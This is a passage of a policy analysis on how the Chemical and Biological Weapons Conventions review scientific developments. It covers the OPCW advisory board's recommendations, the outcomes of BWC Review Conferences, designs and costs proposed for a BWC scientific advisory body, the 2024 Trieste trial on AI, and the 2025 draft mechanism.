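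The board's working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology reported in 2014, and its working group on verification in 2015. The OPCW then put their recommendations, including those on production by synthesis, to the industry cluster, a forum where states discuss inspections of the chemical industry. In June 2019, almost seven years after the 2012 report, OPCW officials told the board that states had "a variety of views" and that the talks were still at a very early stage.

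No attack had made the question urgent. States may also have worried about the extra work. If biological processes counted, governments might have to declare factories that use fermentation to make large amounts of ordinary products, such as fuel alcohol. Inspectors would then have more sites to choose from and would need a good way to pick out the few that mattered.

The board's advice on salts met similar resistance. Some scheduled chemicals can react with an acid to form a salt, which is usually about as toxic but may be a solid instead of a liquid. The schedules include the salts of some chemicals, such as the nerve agent VX and its relatives, but not those of others, such as the nitrogen mustards. In 1998 most of the board's members recommended treating a chemical and its salt alike. Government experts did not support this at meetings in 2000 and 2004, and the board repeated the recommendation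 in 2012.

Schedule 1 identifies the toxin saxitoxin, for example, by a registry number that belongs to one form, but the form that a weapons programme once produced was a salt with a different number. The board thought that Schedule 1 should cover the salt too. Cost probably explains some of the resistance to a general rule on salts. In 2011 the OPCW's staff found that including all salts would most affect declarations of Schedule 3 chemicals, whose salts many industries use. The joint proposal on Novichoks, by contrast, covered salts from the start, and no industry had reason to object.

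### Review Conferences without an agreed result

Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 decision came from a Review Conference. Both came from ordinary annual sessions of the Conference.

The 2013 Review Conference agreed on a final document, which CBW Events' *The Third CWC Review Conference* (2013) describes as a 17-paragraph political declaration and a 136-paragraph review. This agreement did not settle the Novichok question, because governments had a scientific report that treated the evidence as too weak to assess.

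The next Review Conference met from 21 to 30 November 2018, when states were deeply divided over chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning in Salisbury. They did not reach consensus on a final document. The chair instead issued a report that included non-binding recommendations, which states had discussed but not agreed on. The conference "noted" the board's scientific report, meaning it acknowledged the report without endorsing its recommendations.

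The board's work from that year was still useful. Its advice on nerve agents was already part of the debate over the schedules, and its findings on sedating drugs became the basis of the 2021 decision. A separate group of states considering the OPCW's future priorities also included some of the board's recommendations in its final report. Other recommendations made no progress. By June 2019, for example, states had not discussed any proposals in response to the board's advice on Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes.

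Kelle had suggested that governments use the next Review Conference to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies to assassinations as well as wars between states. They could have done this in the conference's political declaration or in a separate statement. But the conference, held from 15 to 19 May 2023, also ended without an agreed final document.

Governments therefore did not agree on a response to the board's 2023 report either, though the Director-General acted on part of it himself by setting up the working group on chemical forensics.

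## How Biological Weapons Convention review conferences examine science

The BWC has no standing body like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Since 1980 its members have examined new science mainly at their Review Conferences, which are held every five years and last two or three weeks. At most of these conferences they have agreed that the treaty still bans every biological weapon that science might make possible. They have not agreed on which advances are the most dangerous or what to do about them.

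### What Article XII leaves open

Article XII of the BWC called for a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty came into force, to review how it was working. The conference had to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article doesn't specify who should gather the evidence or which developments are relevant, and it doesn't require the conference to reach a conclusion about them.

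The five-year interval between review conferences is a custom. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) points out that the treaty article on review conferences mentions only one, and that members have held more because successive conferences called for them. It also concludes that members have "never really undertaken a systematic in-depth review" of new science at any of the conferences.

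The conferences have dealt with science mostly under Article I, which defines what the treaty bans, but Article XII doesn't limit the review to that definition. Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, argued that members should consider new science under every article. For instance, better genetic sequencing might help investigators tell an attack from a natural outbreak, which matters when one state accuses another.

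### From background papers to a final document

A preparatory committee meets some months before each conference and asks for background papers, usually including one on science. In 1980 the science paper was written by the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, the three depositaries that keep the treaty's official copies, with contributions from Hungary and Sweden. For later conferences, UN officials compiled the paper from what governments sent them, and the Implementation Support Unit now does this.

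Few governments contribute to the conferences' reviews of science. Revill and colleagues counted seven contributors in 1986, nine in 1991, seven in 1996, five in 2001 and ten in 2006. Only Sweden, Britain and the United States contributed every time from 1980 to 2006.

The contributions also vary greatly. Pearson described the seven from 1996, which totalled about 31 pages. Britain sent 11 pages on subjects including detectors, vaccines and the microbial control of pests. The United States sent eight pages and Sweden six. Cuba described the work of nine of its own laboratories, and Germany sent one page on protection against biological weapons. Finland reported in one line that it had made no relevant developments.

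Nobody is responsible for combining these papers into one assessment. Some governments explain why a development matters to the treaty, while others only describe it. The officials who compile the papers do not decide which government is right. Revill and colleagues found that delegates had usually discussed the background papers very little.

The conference opens with a general debate. The Committee of the Whole, which is open to all members, then goes through the treaty article by article and collects proposed wording. Meanwhile, individual diplomats try to settle the hardest subjects in smaller groups. At the end, the full conference adopts a final document. This has traditionally included a final declaration, made up of a general political statement and the results of the article-by-article review.

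The rules allow a vote if every effort to reach consensus has failed, but the president must first wait 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. Revill and colleagues doubted that this rule, which members had never used at the time, was practical, since a president is unlikely to give up on consensus before the last day. The conference also covers all its subjects in a single document. CBW Events explained before the 2022 conference that no subject can be treated in isolation, so the president has to assemble a balanced package. A paragraph on science that nobody objects to can therefore be lost because of a dispute about another subject.

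The 1996 conference shows that science papers may have little influence on the agreed wording. Two governments, Chile and the United States, proposed language on new science under Article I, although Chile had not submitted a science paper. The American text was close to what members had agreed in 1991. Chile wanted to add the "components" of biological agents, developments concerning the human genome, and the products of living organisms that could have "potentially adverse physiological effects". The conference accepted the components and a reference to genome studies but left out the phrase on physiological effects, which would have made it much clearer that the BWC covers bioregulators.

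### The understandings on Article I

Some results of the article-by-article review are called additional understandings. These are agreements that interpret a treaty provision or guide members in carrying it out, according to a 2016 conference paper quoted by Revill and colleagues. The table shows how the understandings on science and Article I have developed.

| Conference | New wording | Effect |
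|---|---|---|
| 1980 | "sufficiently comprehensive" | Stated briefly that Article I had covered recent science |
| 1986 | "genetic engineering", "artificially created", "synthetically produced analogues" | Named fields that caused concern, and covered man-made agents and synthetic versions of toxins |
| 1991 | "or altered" | Covered natural agents that somebody has modified |
| 1996 | "molecular biology", "genome studies", "as well as their components" | Named more fields and covered parts of agents |
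| 2001–2002 | None | Members did not agree on a review of the articles |
| 2006 | "life sciences", "other fields of science" | Replaced the list of fields with general terms |
| 2011 and 2016 | No new fields | Kept the 2006 wording in substance |

The 1986 wording probably did the most to protect the ban. The text of Article I leaves room for dispute over whether the treaty covers natural and artificially created microbes as well as toxins. The conference's members declared that it "unequivocally applies" to all of them, decades before anyone could design a virus with software.

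Review conferences have also reached understandings that go beyond science. According to the *Final Document* (1996), using biological agents for anything other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I", although the article doesn't mention use. In 1991, according to the United Nations record, members agreed that open-air experiments with harmful pathogens or toxins are inconsistent with Article I if they have no peaceful justification. The 1991 agreement is a partial precedent for an understanding that mirror bacteria have no peaceful use. Members singled out one activity as suspect, but its legality still depended on its purpose.

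Additional understandings affect how the treaty is interpreted, though they do not amend it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. A statement, accepted by every government present, that the BWC "unequivocally covers" something is strong evidence of such an agreement. A paragraph in which the conference only "notes" or "appeals" is weaker evidence. The BWC has no court of its own to decide such questions, so in practice an understanding works mainly by making it embarrassing for a government to claim the opposite.

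It is less clear whether an understanding still applies when a later conference leaves it out. The 1991 and 1996 declarations omitted the 1986 sentence about synthetic analogues of toxins. The Implementation Support Unit still includes that sentence in its summary of understandings, and diplomats generally treat the understandings as cumulative. But VERTIC's *Background documents*, a reference page for people who apply the treaty, describes a similar overview by the unit as only a guide and refers readers to the official texts.

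Lists of scientific fields cause a related problem, because once a conference has named a field, a later one can't easily drop it without implying that it no longer matters. In mid-2001 Pearson co-directed a workshop in Prague at which 49 people from 19 countries prepared for that year's conference. Speakers described the past five years in their fields, forecast the next five and identified what could be misused. They then considered whether the 1996 wording was broad enough. Participants suggested adding neuroscience, biological pest control, the study of proteins and bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data). They also saw advantages in writing "life sciences" instead of listing fields, and the 2006 conference used that term.

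The Prague workshop was closer to a scientific review than most of the work at the conferences themselves, but its results still had to fit into a diplomatic declaration. Participants talked at length about an Australian experiment, published that February, in which researchers added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the modified virus could overcome mice's inherited resistance to the disease. This raised the worry that someone might do the same to a human virus, and participants discussed whether anyone should monitor such research. For the declaration, however, Pearson mainly concluded from the experiment that members should again stress teaching scientists about the treaty.

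The broad definition in Article I explains much of this. It almost always covers new kinds of agents, and there is no list of agents to update, so a BWC conference can do little under Article I except repeat that the ban is comprehensive. But new science can matter a great deal without affecting the definition. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that scientific advances could make biological weapons seem more useful, weaken export controls or improve the detection of outbreaks.

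### Science meetings between conferences

Members began holding annual meetings in 2003. Experts met first each year, and a meeting of States Parties later considered their discussions. The topics changed each year and often concerned policy more than new science. In 2005, for example, members discussed codes of conduct for scientists.

The 2011 Review Conference made science a standing agenda item for the meetings from 2012 to 2015 and chose a topic for each year, beginning with tools such as DNA sequencing and synthesis. The programme was hard to adapt. In 2012, a few months after members had fixed the topics, researchers showed that they could program a bacterial system called CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen point, which made genome editing far easier. Delegates could raise genome editing under broader headings, but it did not become the set topic of an expert meeting until 2018.

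Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli summarise other faults that the InterAcademy Partnership found with the expert meetings. Too many contributors were not specialists, and the invited scientists often did not explain what their subject meant for the treaty. Useful discussions at side events rarely fed into the formal work, and governments with specific questions did not get answers.

From 2018, members set aside two days a year for an expert meeting on science, one of five expert meetings on different parts of the treaty. Its agenda covered risks and benefits, with "particular attention to positive implications", as well as risk assessment, codes of conduct and the work of other international organisations. The emphasis on benefits probably reflects many developing countries' worry that talk of risk will become a reason to deny them technology.

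The 2019 science meeting took place in Geneva on 31 July and 2 August. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019), 96 delegations attended, just over half of the membership, along with 31 non-governmental organisations and research institutes. Governments submitted seven working papers. The three independent experts who spoke as guests were all from American institutions, and one delegation called for more geographical diversity.

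The discussion seems to have been quite good. Delegates heard how widespread genetic sequencing, simpler diagnostic tests and 3D printing of medicines might help in a severe pandemic. They compared numerical methods of assessing risk with expert judgement. Several years before the OPCW had a working group on AI, they also discussed what might happen as AI, cyber technology and biotechnology came together.

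Hardly any of this appears in the agreed part of the report, which lists who spoke on each of the four subjects and adds that "various views were expressed". The chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, summarized the substance of the discussion in an annex, which the meeting noted "had not been agreed and had no status". He generally didn't name the governments that had put forward each view, so a reader can't easily tell which countries would need persuading.

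One government proposed that the meeting recommend a scientific advisory committee. Some delegations objected on procedural grounds and others disliked the wording, though several said they could support a more neutral endorsement of regular science review. The meeting adopted neither the proposal nor the neutral endorsement, and asked the chair to record the proposal in his summary.

Any conclusion would have needed consensus at the expert meeting, at that year's meeting of States Parties and at the next Review Conference. The pandemic delayed the meetings planned for 2020. When the Review Conference met in 2022, it regretted that members had reached no consensus on the deliberations or any possible outcomes of the five expert meetings. Three years of scientific discussion had therefore led to no agreed finding.

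### The conferences of 2001, 2016 and 2022

The 2001 conference began about two months after the first of the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States. The convention's members were already bitter about the collapse of talks on a verification protocol that summer, but they had a draft final declaration by the morning of the last day. The United States then proposed ending the mandate of the group that had been negotiating the protocol and holding annual meetings instead. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, no other country favoured ending the mandate. Members suspended the conference for almost a year to avoid outright failure.

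When the treaty's members met again in November 2002, they agreed on the annual meetings but not on a review of the articles. They therefore adopted no new understanding on Article I between 1996 and 2006. In those ten years, scientists published the human genome, carried out the mousepox experiment and built a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The treaty covered any hostile use of this work, but its members did not jointly assess the work itself.

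Preparations for the 2016 conference went much better. The preparatory committee spent five days on substantive issues that August, and one experienced observer told Revill and colleagues that it was the most productive such meeting the observer had attended. Finland, Iran, Norway, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States all backed papers on improving science review. But they wanted different things, and disputes over sanctions and export controls spread into the rest of the conference.

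Members adopted a final declaration in 2016 that again affirmed the scope of Article I, but they didn't agree on a better way to review science or on what to discuss in the following years. They decided only to hold annual meetings, and left the first meeting, in December 2017, to work out a programme. The standing agenda item on science had ended in 2015, so members held no expert meeting on science in 2016 or 2017.

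The 2022 review conference failed even to reaffirm the ban. According to Lentzos in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, members had the usual background paper on science, though the preparatory committee requested it four months after it requested eight others. The Committee of the Whole met 11 times to go through the articles but could not agree. On the last day the president presented a draft final declaration, but members could not agree on that either.

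The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) therefore contains no statement on Article I. It doesn't assess any scientific development, although by then a pandemic had killed millions of people and AI systems could predict the shapes of most proteins. It leaves almost all work on science for later. Members assigned the subject to the new BWC Working Group, decided to develop an advisory mechanism and repeated that the next Review Conference should take new science into account.

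Science was probably not the main cause of the failure. Russia had accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, and few governments other than Russia's closest allies accepted this. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) that it was hard to see how members could have agreed on Article VI, which deals with complaints to the Security Council. The conference adopted no declaration, so the members' statement on Article I was lost too. To try to reach consensus, members also dropped a widely supported endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct.

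### Has reaffirmation been enough?

Defenders of the Review Conferences can point out that the ban has kept its full scope for half a century. Pearson argued that reaffirmations prevent governments from mistakenly believing that a new technology falls outside Article I. He also saw the wording grow more confident, from a belief in 1980 that the article had covered recent science to a reaffirmation by 1996 that it applied to all such developments. Members achieved this without a permanent scientific staff or an amendment.

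It is hard to know how much the reaffirmations mattered, because the original wording of Article I might have been enough. They did not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union contributed to the science papers for 1980, 1986 and 1991 while it ran a huge biological weapons programme, whose existence President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. But the Soviet government hid the programme rather than arguing that new science had made it legal. This suggests that the definition was still accepted, even though the treaty gave other members no good way to find the weapons.

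Seeking reaffirmation can also backfire. The participants in Prague considered asking the 2001 conference to confirm that the BWC, unlike the CWC, has no exception for law enforcement. They saw that if members discussed the statement but did not adopt it, a government might claim that the exception existed. The failure in 2022 was less harmful because it arose mainly from other disputes, and the earlier understandings still stand. But the latest agreed statement on Article I dates from 2016, and members are not due to have another chance to agree on one until 2027.

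The argument that the system provides no analysis or warning is stronger. A health ministry can't learn which experiments to watch from a statement that the treaty covers everything, and an export official can't learn which machines have become more dangerous. Governments with large research establishments can work this out for themselves. Most others have neither contributed a science paper nor received a joint assessment.

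Biology also changes a lot in the five years between Review Conferences. By April 2001, according to Pearson, scientists had sequenced the complete genomes of about 46 organisms and were working on another 159, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. Participants in Prague were already asking whether Review Conferences were too infrequent. The annual meetings gave members more chances to talk, but the consensus rule kept them from turning what they heard into shared advice.

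So the conferences have interpreted the treaty fairly well but assessed science badly. Members could at least protect the interpretation better. In 1980 the United States and others suspected that an anthrax outbreak the year before in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from weapons work. Delegates at that year's review conference put off discussing it until they had agreed on the final declaration, which preserved their statement on Article I. A future conference could similarly adopt its understanding on Article I early, as a separate decision. Any government could still block it, but would have to object to the statement itself.

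## Designs proposed for a biological science advisory body

Members of the BWC have been proposing better ways to review science since their first Review Conference in 1980. Most proposals called for either a meeting open to experts from every State Party or a small board of specialists. A 2021 study suggested a hybrid: a large open body would gather information and a small committee would turn it into advice. Scientists tested this design in Trieste in 2024, with AI as the subject.

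### Proposals from 1980 to 2022

The table shows the main proposals that Revill and colleagues collected for UNIDIR's 2021 study of science review.

| Year | Proposed by | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Argentina | Periodic evaluation of new science |
| 1986 | Soviet Union, Hungary, East Germany | A group of scientists to study advances relevant to compliance |
| 2001 | European Union | A scientific advisory panel |
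| 2006 | Twelve Latin American states | Meetings of government experts |
| 2011 | Australia, Japan, New Zealand | An annual review, on topics that members choose each year |
| 2016 | Russia | A committee of 20 |
| 2016 | United States | A body open to experts from every state, probably one or two each |
| 2016 | Britain | A group of government experts, meeting for a week each spring |
| 2016 | Finland, Norway, Sweden | A body open to experts from every state |
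| 2019 | Germany, Netherlands, Sweden | A forum of 21, with a longer list of experts to call on |

By 2016 the choice was between an open body and a limited one. Russia proposed a committee resembling the OPCW's scientific advisory board. The treaty's three regional groups would appoint its members for five years. The committee would meet for five days a year and report minority views if its members could not agree. Spain stressed independence from politics, while Iran wanted the review to help countries share technology. Switzerland wrote at least five papers on science review between 2015 and 2017, one of them for the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2017). Sweden changed its position, supporting an open body in 2016 and a forum of 21 people in 2019.

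National academies of science compared the two models at a roundtable in April 2016, with participants from 13 countries. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2016), participants did not settle on either model but broadly agreed that a review every five years was too infrequent and that the experts would need a flexible agenda.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, then held workshops to look for common ground. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, participants in the first workshop agreed that the process should be independent and strictly technical, but did not agree on the body's size, composition or members' qualifications. The United States presented the workshops' findings in a working paper, *A Scientific and Technological Advisory Process* (BWC/MSP/2020/MX.2/WP.7), at a meeting of BWC members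 in September 2021. The pandemic had delayed the meeting from 2020, as explained in *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021), a briefing from the civil society network BWPP. The working paper reported "broad support" for a more structured process, and several delegations welcomed it, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2021).

States had draft terms of reference and rules of procedure available at the 2022 Review Conference, but they did not adopt a design. They decided only to "develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism, as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

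### What states told UNIDIR

For the 2021 study, Revill and colleagues examined 20 science review bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies and read past proposals. They also surveyed all 183 countries then in the treaty. Forty-two replied: 17 from the Western group, seven from the Eastern European group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states. A few governments sent conflicting answers from different departments, so the researchers had to ask them for a single reply. They warned that the results were not statistically representative. Governments that cared about science review were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate support for it.

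Thirty-nine of the 42 respondents called a review mechanism important or essential, but they wanted it for different reasons. All 41 who answered a question about risks thought it important or essential that the mechanism cover risks. Only 28 of 40 thought the same about international cooperation, including 16 of the 17 non-aligned respondents but only seven of the 16 Western ones.

Twenty-three respondents preferred a limited number of participants, and 12 preferred an open body. Western and non-aligned respondents were each divided on this question. Most respondents wanted reports to include minority views, and 16 of 40 supported some form of voting. Nearly all wanted the body to make recommendations, although the researchers found it unclear how governments would use them.

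The bodies the researchers compared varied greatly in size. The European Commission had seven chief scientific advisers with a staff of 20, while the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had a board of 16 to 18. The science body of the UN climate convention was open to every member. In many of these organisations, a director-general or similar official helps choose the questions. The BWC has no such official, so its members can't simply copy the OPCW's board. They would have to decide who appoints the experts, who asks them questions and who responds to their reports.

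### Three designs and their costs

Revill and colleagues worked out a version of each design and estimated its annual cost.

| | Limited | Open | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20–30 experts whom states nominate | One or two experts from any interested state | An open meeting, then a committee of 20 |
| Meetings | One week, then three days | One week | One week (open), then three days (committee) |
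| Report | Members draft it at their second meeting | Participants finish it online | Staff write a technical report, and the committee adds implications and advice |
| Travel | $166,150 | $82,400 | $155,408 |
| Staff post | $188,580 | $188,580 | $188,580 |
| Rooms and translation | $50,360 | $48,050 | $55,885 |
| **Total** | **$405,090** | **$319,030** | **$399,873** |

The largest single cost in each design is one new post in the Implementation Support Unit. Each would add 15% to 19% to the BWC's 2023 costs. Many states pay such small shares of the budget that they would each owe less than $100 a year.

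The open design looks cheapest partly because its budget covers travel for only 20 experts, all from low- and middle-income countries. Other governments would pay for their own experts' travel. If 100 experts attended at the same average cost, those governments would spend about another $330,000.

The hybrid budget has small inconsistencies, such as allowing for 25 committee members instead of 20, but correcting them would change the total by less than $10,000. The estimates also leave out interpretation, which would add much more. At the 2016 roundtable, participants heard that a dedicated staff member would cost about as much as four days of meetings with simultaneous interpretation. On that basis, an interpreted day costs roughly $47,000, and interpreting all eight days of the limited or hybrid design would nearly double its cost. A small committee could save money by working only in English,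 but this would exclude some good scientists.

### Trade-offs between the designs

A small board's independence depends partly on who chooses its members. Under Russia's proposal, the regional groups would have chosen them. In UNIDIR's hybrid, the chair of the annual meeting would select them from governments' nominees. An open body needs no selection because governments can send whomever they like, but one of UNIDIR's interviewees said that such meetings can look political. Participants in the 2016 roundtable also considered having the experts advise the Implementation Support Unit, much as the OPCW's board advises the Director-General. They broadly agreed that the unit was too small for this and that the advice should go to states.

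An open body can draw on more fields and more countries. Some governments consider openness a matter of principle, and one told UNIDIR that all members "have the right to participate in any discussion under the convention". But if the experts change every year, many will know little about the treaty and may make impractical recommendations. Members of a small board have time to learn what diplomats need, but 25 people can't cover all of biology, let alone AI, so they would need temporary working groups. Revill and colleagues pointed out that these groups would add people, and that not every state would send someone to an open meeting, so the two designs might involve similar numbers in practice.

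How quickly the experts could respond depends mostly on who sets the agenda. If Review Conferences chose the topics, review of an unexpected discovery might have to wait five years, and one government could block a topic it disliked. Annual meetings could act sooner but would also need consensus. Letting the experts choose topics within broad limits would be fastest, although Revill and colleagues doubted that states would accept this.

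One group at the 2016 roundtable thought that agreeing on a report's text in an open meeting would take too much time away from discussing science. A chair could write the report alone, but it would carry less weight than an agreed text, as with the chair's summary of the 2019 expert meeting.

The hybrid avoids some of these problems by leaving the advice to the committee. But it requires two rounds of work, and if the open body met only once a year, a discovery made just after its meeting could wait a year for the next one.

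### The Trieste trial

The InterAcademy Partnership and the US national academies tested the hybrid design in two stages. On 14 November 2023 they held an online meeting to represent the open body, with morning and afternoon sessions on the same agenda so that people in different time zones could take part. In February 2024 a smaller group met in Trieste to represent the committee. It consisted of 38 experts from 32 countries (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

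The InterAcademy Partnership's technical report, *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes how the organisers staged the second meeting. They appointed a chair, four vice-chairs, two rapporteurs and a science adviser, Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. After three briefings and a general discussion, participants split into two groups, each of which considered how AI might help or harm security, biotechnology and international cooperation. Forman drafted a report overnight, and the participants revised and informally endorsed it the next day but did not try to agree on recommendations.

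The experts wanted AI to be monitored continuously and suggested making it a standing item on a future advisory body's agenda. They also proposed a plain guide to AI for governments and a temporary working group, including virologists, biochemists and AI specialists, to study AI further. They knew of no reported attempt to make a biological weapon with AI. They considered disinformation a real danger, since fake research papers could mislead officials during an outbreak or weaken confidence that states were obeying the treaty. AI could also help governments screen DNA orders, spot outbreaks and compare BWC members' annual declarations. It might find suspicious patterns of purchases, but it probably could not reveal the buyer's intent.

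The participants disagreed on several points:

- Some thought AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share. Others thought it could widen the gap because poor countries lack the money and expertise to use it well. The report notes that the optimistic discussion had not considered those costs.
- Some saw AI as a possible "game-changer" for biological weapons. There was also concern that attention to AI would distract governments from familiar pathogens, which an attacker might find easier to get.
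- Excessive regulation might harm biosecurity, but restricting access to AI tools to reduce the risks might also limit international cooperation.
- Open data would let others check AI models, but some data might be too sensitive to publish.

The report doesn't identify who held which view because the organisers applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This probably made the discussion franker, but governments can't tell from the report how many experts supported each side.

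Some of the experts' technical judgements soon became outdated. For example, they listed AI's inability to reason its way to new research questions and hypotheses as a limitation, though they expected such limits to ease over time. That expectation is a good reason to monitor AI continuously instead of writing one report.

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) reports that the organisers judged the format a success. They concluded that the hybrid was more than a political compromise, because the open stage identified topics and the small meeting examined them more deeply. They recommended practical measures such as name tags that identified people as individuals rather than country representatives. They estimated that a permanent board would need about a month for the drafting that Forman did overnight.

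The trial showed that a diverse group could agree on a useful summary of a difficult subject in two days. The evidence for two stages is weaker. The organisers held the online meeting to narrow the question, but according to their own technical report, the groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues again. The "open" stage was also by invitation only. Governments did not control who took part and had no recommendations to dispute, so the trial could not test how well the format would work under political pressure.

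### Choosing topics and recording dissent

The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific organisations, formed an expert group in August 2024 to advise the BWC negotiators. Its paper, *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), recommended that scientists chair the advisory body and that governments find their nominees through open calls. It also recommended that governments asking for advice explain why they need it and how they will use it, and that the experts be free to take up new subjects between the annual and five-yearly meetings.

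To help the experts choose topics, the paper proposed scoring each one from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, novelty, technical maturity, potential for use as a weapon and feasibility of regulation. This would make the choice more transparent, but the paper doesn't specify how to weight the criteria. Mirror bacteria would score low on maturity, so a simple total might rank them below a less dangerous technology that already exists. The experts would therefore need a way to override the scores.

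Forman and colleagues also worried that if a report identified dissenting scientists, governments might judge the arguments by the scientists' nationalities. The paper therefore recommended giving firm advice only where the experts agreed. Where they disagreed, the report should explain what remained unresolved and include all the views without the scientists' nationalities. It could also include how confident the experts were in a finding, as the UN climate panel's reports do.

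According to UNIDIR (2026), speakers at a dialogue it held with the Implementation Support Unit in August 2026 were more positive about dissent. They said that openly recording disagreement can be legitimate and is often more useful. The speakers, who included people with experience of the OPCW's board and the UN Secretary-General's board, also agreed that a BWC body should be strictly advisory. They recommended short briefs and informal meetings to explain the science to diplomats.

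A report could satisfy both groups by recording the dissenters' reasons but not their names, though readers could not then tell whether a dissenting scientist worked for a government with something to gain from doubt. Publishing declarations of interests for all members would help a little. Of the 39 states that answered UNIDIR's question on independence, 24 supported having members declare competing interests.

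### Doubts about the need for a new body

Some participants in the 2016 roundtable thought the existing expert meetings had been useful because they brought scientists and diplomats together and gave governments access to a wide range of knowledge. Others replied that the scientific work was overlooked amid the treaty's general business and needed its own meeting and report. The next round of expert meetings produced no agreed findings, which supported their view.

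Participants also discussed whether a single scientific adviser, as some national governments have, might be enough. This would be cheap and quick, but many of them thought a larger group from several countries would suit the BWC better. That seems right, because governments that distrusted the adviser's country could easily dismiss the advice.

Another worry was that governments could use long technical discussions to put off political decisions. Participants stressed that the experts should keep to technical questions, but this only partly addresses the worry, since technical questions can cause delay too. Fixed deadlines, which they also discussed, would probably help more.

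Governments can also review science themselves, and the 2016 participants expected them to continue. But few share the results. Forman and colleagues counted only 12 states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement as a group, that submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. A joint body would help most of the others, though each government would still have to act on the advice at home, which it can do without a collective decision. In 2016, for example, the OPCW's board received a question about fine details of molecular structure, and its answer led Britain to update the way it applies the CWC.

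The three doubtful states in UNIDIR's survey raised objections that were more political. One was that a science mechanism was unjustified while the BWC had no system of verification. Advice on laboratory oversight or outbreak detection can help governments even without inspectors, though advisers couldn't find a hidden weapons programme. The lack of inspectors also makes shared technical knowledge more necessary when governments judge each other's compliance.

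The other objection was that states should first create a mechanism for cooperation in peaceful biology under Article X. Revill and colleagues replied that science review was unlikely to win consensus unless it was part of a wider package. The 2022 Review Conference took a similar approach, and its decision to develop a cooperation mechanism appears immediately before its decision on scientific advice.

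## The advisory mechanism in the draft text

Under paragraph 19 of the 2022 Review Conference's decisions, the future advisory mechanism was to "review and assess" scientific developments relevant to the BWC and advise States Parties. The paragraph did not create the mechanism but left the BWC Working Group to recommend a design, which a later conference could adopt. The group had 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, during which it also had to cover six other subjects, including verification and cooperation in peaceful biology.

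On 1 October 2025 the BWC Working Group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, submitted a draft final report. Its third annex sets out the whole advisory mechanism in a decision to establish it, terms of reference and regulations. States have not adopted the annex, and in 2026 they rewrote parts of it.

### Two standing bodies and temporary groups

The mechanism would be purely advisory, with no authority over policy. It closely resembles the hybrid design that UNIDIR priced in 2021.

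The open body is the Review Group. Each State Party could nominate one expert, so the group could have as many as 189 members. It would meet for four days a year, make a general assessment of its assigned topics and send the assessment to the Reporting Committee. The committee, with up to 25 members, would hold two three-day meetings to consider the same topics and would write a report with findings and recommendations. Both documents would go to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Before each Review Conference, the mechanism would also prepare a broad study of what new science means for the treaty.

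States could set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people, with a narrow assignment and a deadline, for a question that needed special expertise. The Reporting Committee could recommend such a group, and the mechanism's chair would then propose it to governments in writing. The proposal would take effect unless a government objected before a deadline, an arrangement called a silence procedure. The group would need enough money to start, and governments would have to approve its members through a second silence procedure. Members could come from outside the two standing bodies but would have to be citizens of States Parties.

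A chair and two vice-chairs would lead the mechanism, and each temporary group would have one of them as its chair. The chair of the mechanism would draft the agendas and handle conflicts of interest. The three leaders could suspend or dismiss a member who broke the code of conduct.

### Choosing topics and experts

The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus. The annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign specific topics within those themes. Either governments or the experts could propose these topics. Members of each body could also add items to its agenda if the items fit its mandate.

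The experts' ability to propose topics matters. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), warned that many diplomats imagine they can simply ask a question and have experts answer it. In practice, the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question, and the experts may know of something important that the diplomats did not think to ask about.

All members would serve as individuals, normally for three years, with one possible renewal. Some of the first members, chosen by lottery, would serve only two years so that the whole membership didn't change at once. Governments would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee, and the Review Conference would appoint members after consultations. It would aim for a spread of scientific fields and regions and a balance of men and women. Candidates could come from universities, research institutes,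 biotechnology companies and military organisations, and those who already knew the treaty would have an advantage.

The terms of office in the October draft do not match the schedule of Review Conferences. The draft leaves the committee's term blank in one place but sets three years as the general rule for both bodies. Since Review Conferences are about five years apart, three-year seats would expire about two years before the next conference could fill them. The draft allows one renewal but doesn't specify who would grant it. A five-year term that matched the conference cycle would be simpler.

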